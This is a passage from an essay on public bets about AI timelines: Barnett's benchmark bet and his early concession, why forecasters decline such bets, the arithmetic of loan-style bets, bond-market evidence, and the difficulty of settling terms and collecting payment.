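| AI scores over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
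| AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | This was probably easier than he had been told |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away | He still thought this one was right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in their lives |

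Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger, who later withheld his own reasons in Sotala's thread, took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, because although GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 subjects. But he thought he was very likely to lose and preferred to pay at once. One of the winners accepted the money, but asked to be able to return it if things turned out unexpectedly well for humanity.

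Barnett's timeline got shorter, but he still didn't expect AGI soon. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he allowed for deliberate delays, unrelated disasters and a 15% chance that his whole approach was wrong. Without those allowances, he would have bet weakly on AI transforming the economy before 2039. One commenter thought that losing the bet committed him to the original post's dates, 2025–2029. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and changing the world.

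He was right about that. Suppose his early loss was 90% likely if AGI was coming by 2029 and 60% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a credence of 20% to about 27%. Three years after the offer, another commenter noticed that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, while the robot and self-driving conditions were still unmet. So the bet was good evidence that Barnett had underestimated progress on tests, but he and people with short timelines disagreed about what such progress leads to.

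Some readers complained that the offer was misleading because it came without an argument. Barnett replied that it was only a bet, and that people would make fewer bets if each one needed an argument, since writing out one's views can take many hours. That is a fair defence of betting, but readers learned almost nothing from the offer about why he expected to win.

### Why people refuse

Few people accepted Barnett's terms, and one reader wondered whether this showed a difference between what people believed and what they said. But someone who agreed with the original post could sensibly have refused. Suppose they gave dangerous AI by 2030 a 30% chance, were sure that at least two of the seven events would happen in that case, and thought two would happen half the time otherwise. Their chance of winning was then:

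0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

The 2030 bet was worth taking only for someone who thought their chance of winning was above 75%. Even someone certain of winning would have tied up their money for nearly eight years to gain 33%, or less than 4% a year.

Bets on AGI itself have a more basic problem. Suppose Tess gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within four years and thinks money will be useless afterwards. If she wins an ordinary bet, she gets paid when she no longer needs the money, so she would do better to receive it now. The economist Bryan Caplan made this kind of bet with Yudkowsky by paying him at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him a payout if the world hasn't ended by January 2030.

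Suppose Sami, a sceptic, offers Tess $1,000 now if she promises to repay some larger amount R in four years, unless AGI has come. Ignoring interest, she breaks even when:

R = $1,000 / (1 − 0.5) = $2,000

If a bank will lend her $1,000 at 8%, she should turn Sami down when R is close to $2,000, even though she means what she says about AGI. She would owe the bank about $1,360 after four years, much less than she would owe Sami. She would owe the bank after AGI too, but she doesn't expect to care about money by then.

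Sami could ask for less, but he has alternatives too. If he could earn 7% a year elsewhere, his $1,000 would grow to about $1,311. He gives AGI a 5% chance, so he needs $1,311 / 0.95, or about $1,380, and Tess won't pay more than $1,360. They can't agree on terms even though her credence is ten times his. If the cheapest loan she could get were at 15%, she would owe about $1,749 on it, so any repayment between $1,380 and $1,749 would suit them both.

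*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* reports a bet that runs until the end of 2027. The bet is about extinction, so it would reveal little about AGI's date if AGI arrived in 2027 and nobody died. One person in the discussion could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%.

Other people refuse to bet because the stakes are too low. When a sceptic offered bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines, one forecaster thought even that might be too little to be worth it. Another, who gave a 50% chance to humanity passing a "point of no return" by 2030, said he needed knowledge and capable people to help with his work, not money.

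Accepting or offering a bet doesn't reveal much either. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered to risk $1,000 to win $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Taken literally, those odds make sense only for someone who gives it at least a 91% chance, but the author said they were meant to make a small bet interesting. The author had also left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety, which is a much more expensive sign of sincerity but still doesn't show that the belief is right.

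Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for similar evidence in the bond market. They argue that investors who expected AGI soon would save less or borrow more, whether they expected it to bring great wealth or extinction, and that this would push up real interest rates. Long-term rates were low when they wrote. Either investors were right not to expect AGI soon, or anyone who knew better could have made a lot of money. The low rates are decent evidence of what investors believed, but much weaker evidence about AI, because most investors had probably never studied the question.

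### Settling up and getting paid

Barnett and Besiroglu defined their terms carefully. For the dishwashing robot, they named a study of how long people take to do the job, and planned to ask the robot's makers about any dispute. People still disagreed about what the terms meant. When the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer, someone suggested that it might satisfy the $1 billion condition, and Barnett had to explain that the condition concerned the cost of one training run. He said he was considering conceding because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

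One person who wanted to take the 2030 bet asked for it to be cancelled if the major labs deliberately slowed down. Someone else asked whether the months OpenAI had just spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it would count, and the first person wasn't sure. A bet on "AGI" would be even harder to settle. The offer to Burja relied on a question at Metaculus, a forecasting site, which gives both sides a neutral judge. But either of them could win under that question's definition and still think the other had been right about AGI.

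Loan-style bets also carry *counterparty risk*, the chance that the other side won't pay. Tess expects money to be useless in a few years, so she has reason to spend all of Sami's $1,000. If he thinks there is a 10% chance she won't repay him, he needs about $1,533 instead of $1,380. He could ask her to set aside something valuable as security, but this partly defeats the purpose of giving her money early. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one reader argued that someone who has to lock up twice what they receive, plus more as security, would do better to donate some of their own money straight away.

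The forecaster who needed help more than money suggested a different trade. For five years, capable people with longer timelines would act as if his timeline were correct, and after that he would act as if theirs were. He would get help before AGI, when he would value it. But the others would have to do their part first and could not make him do his.
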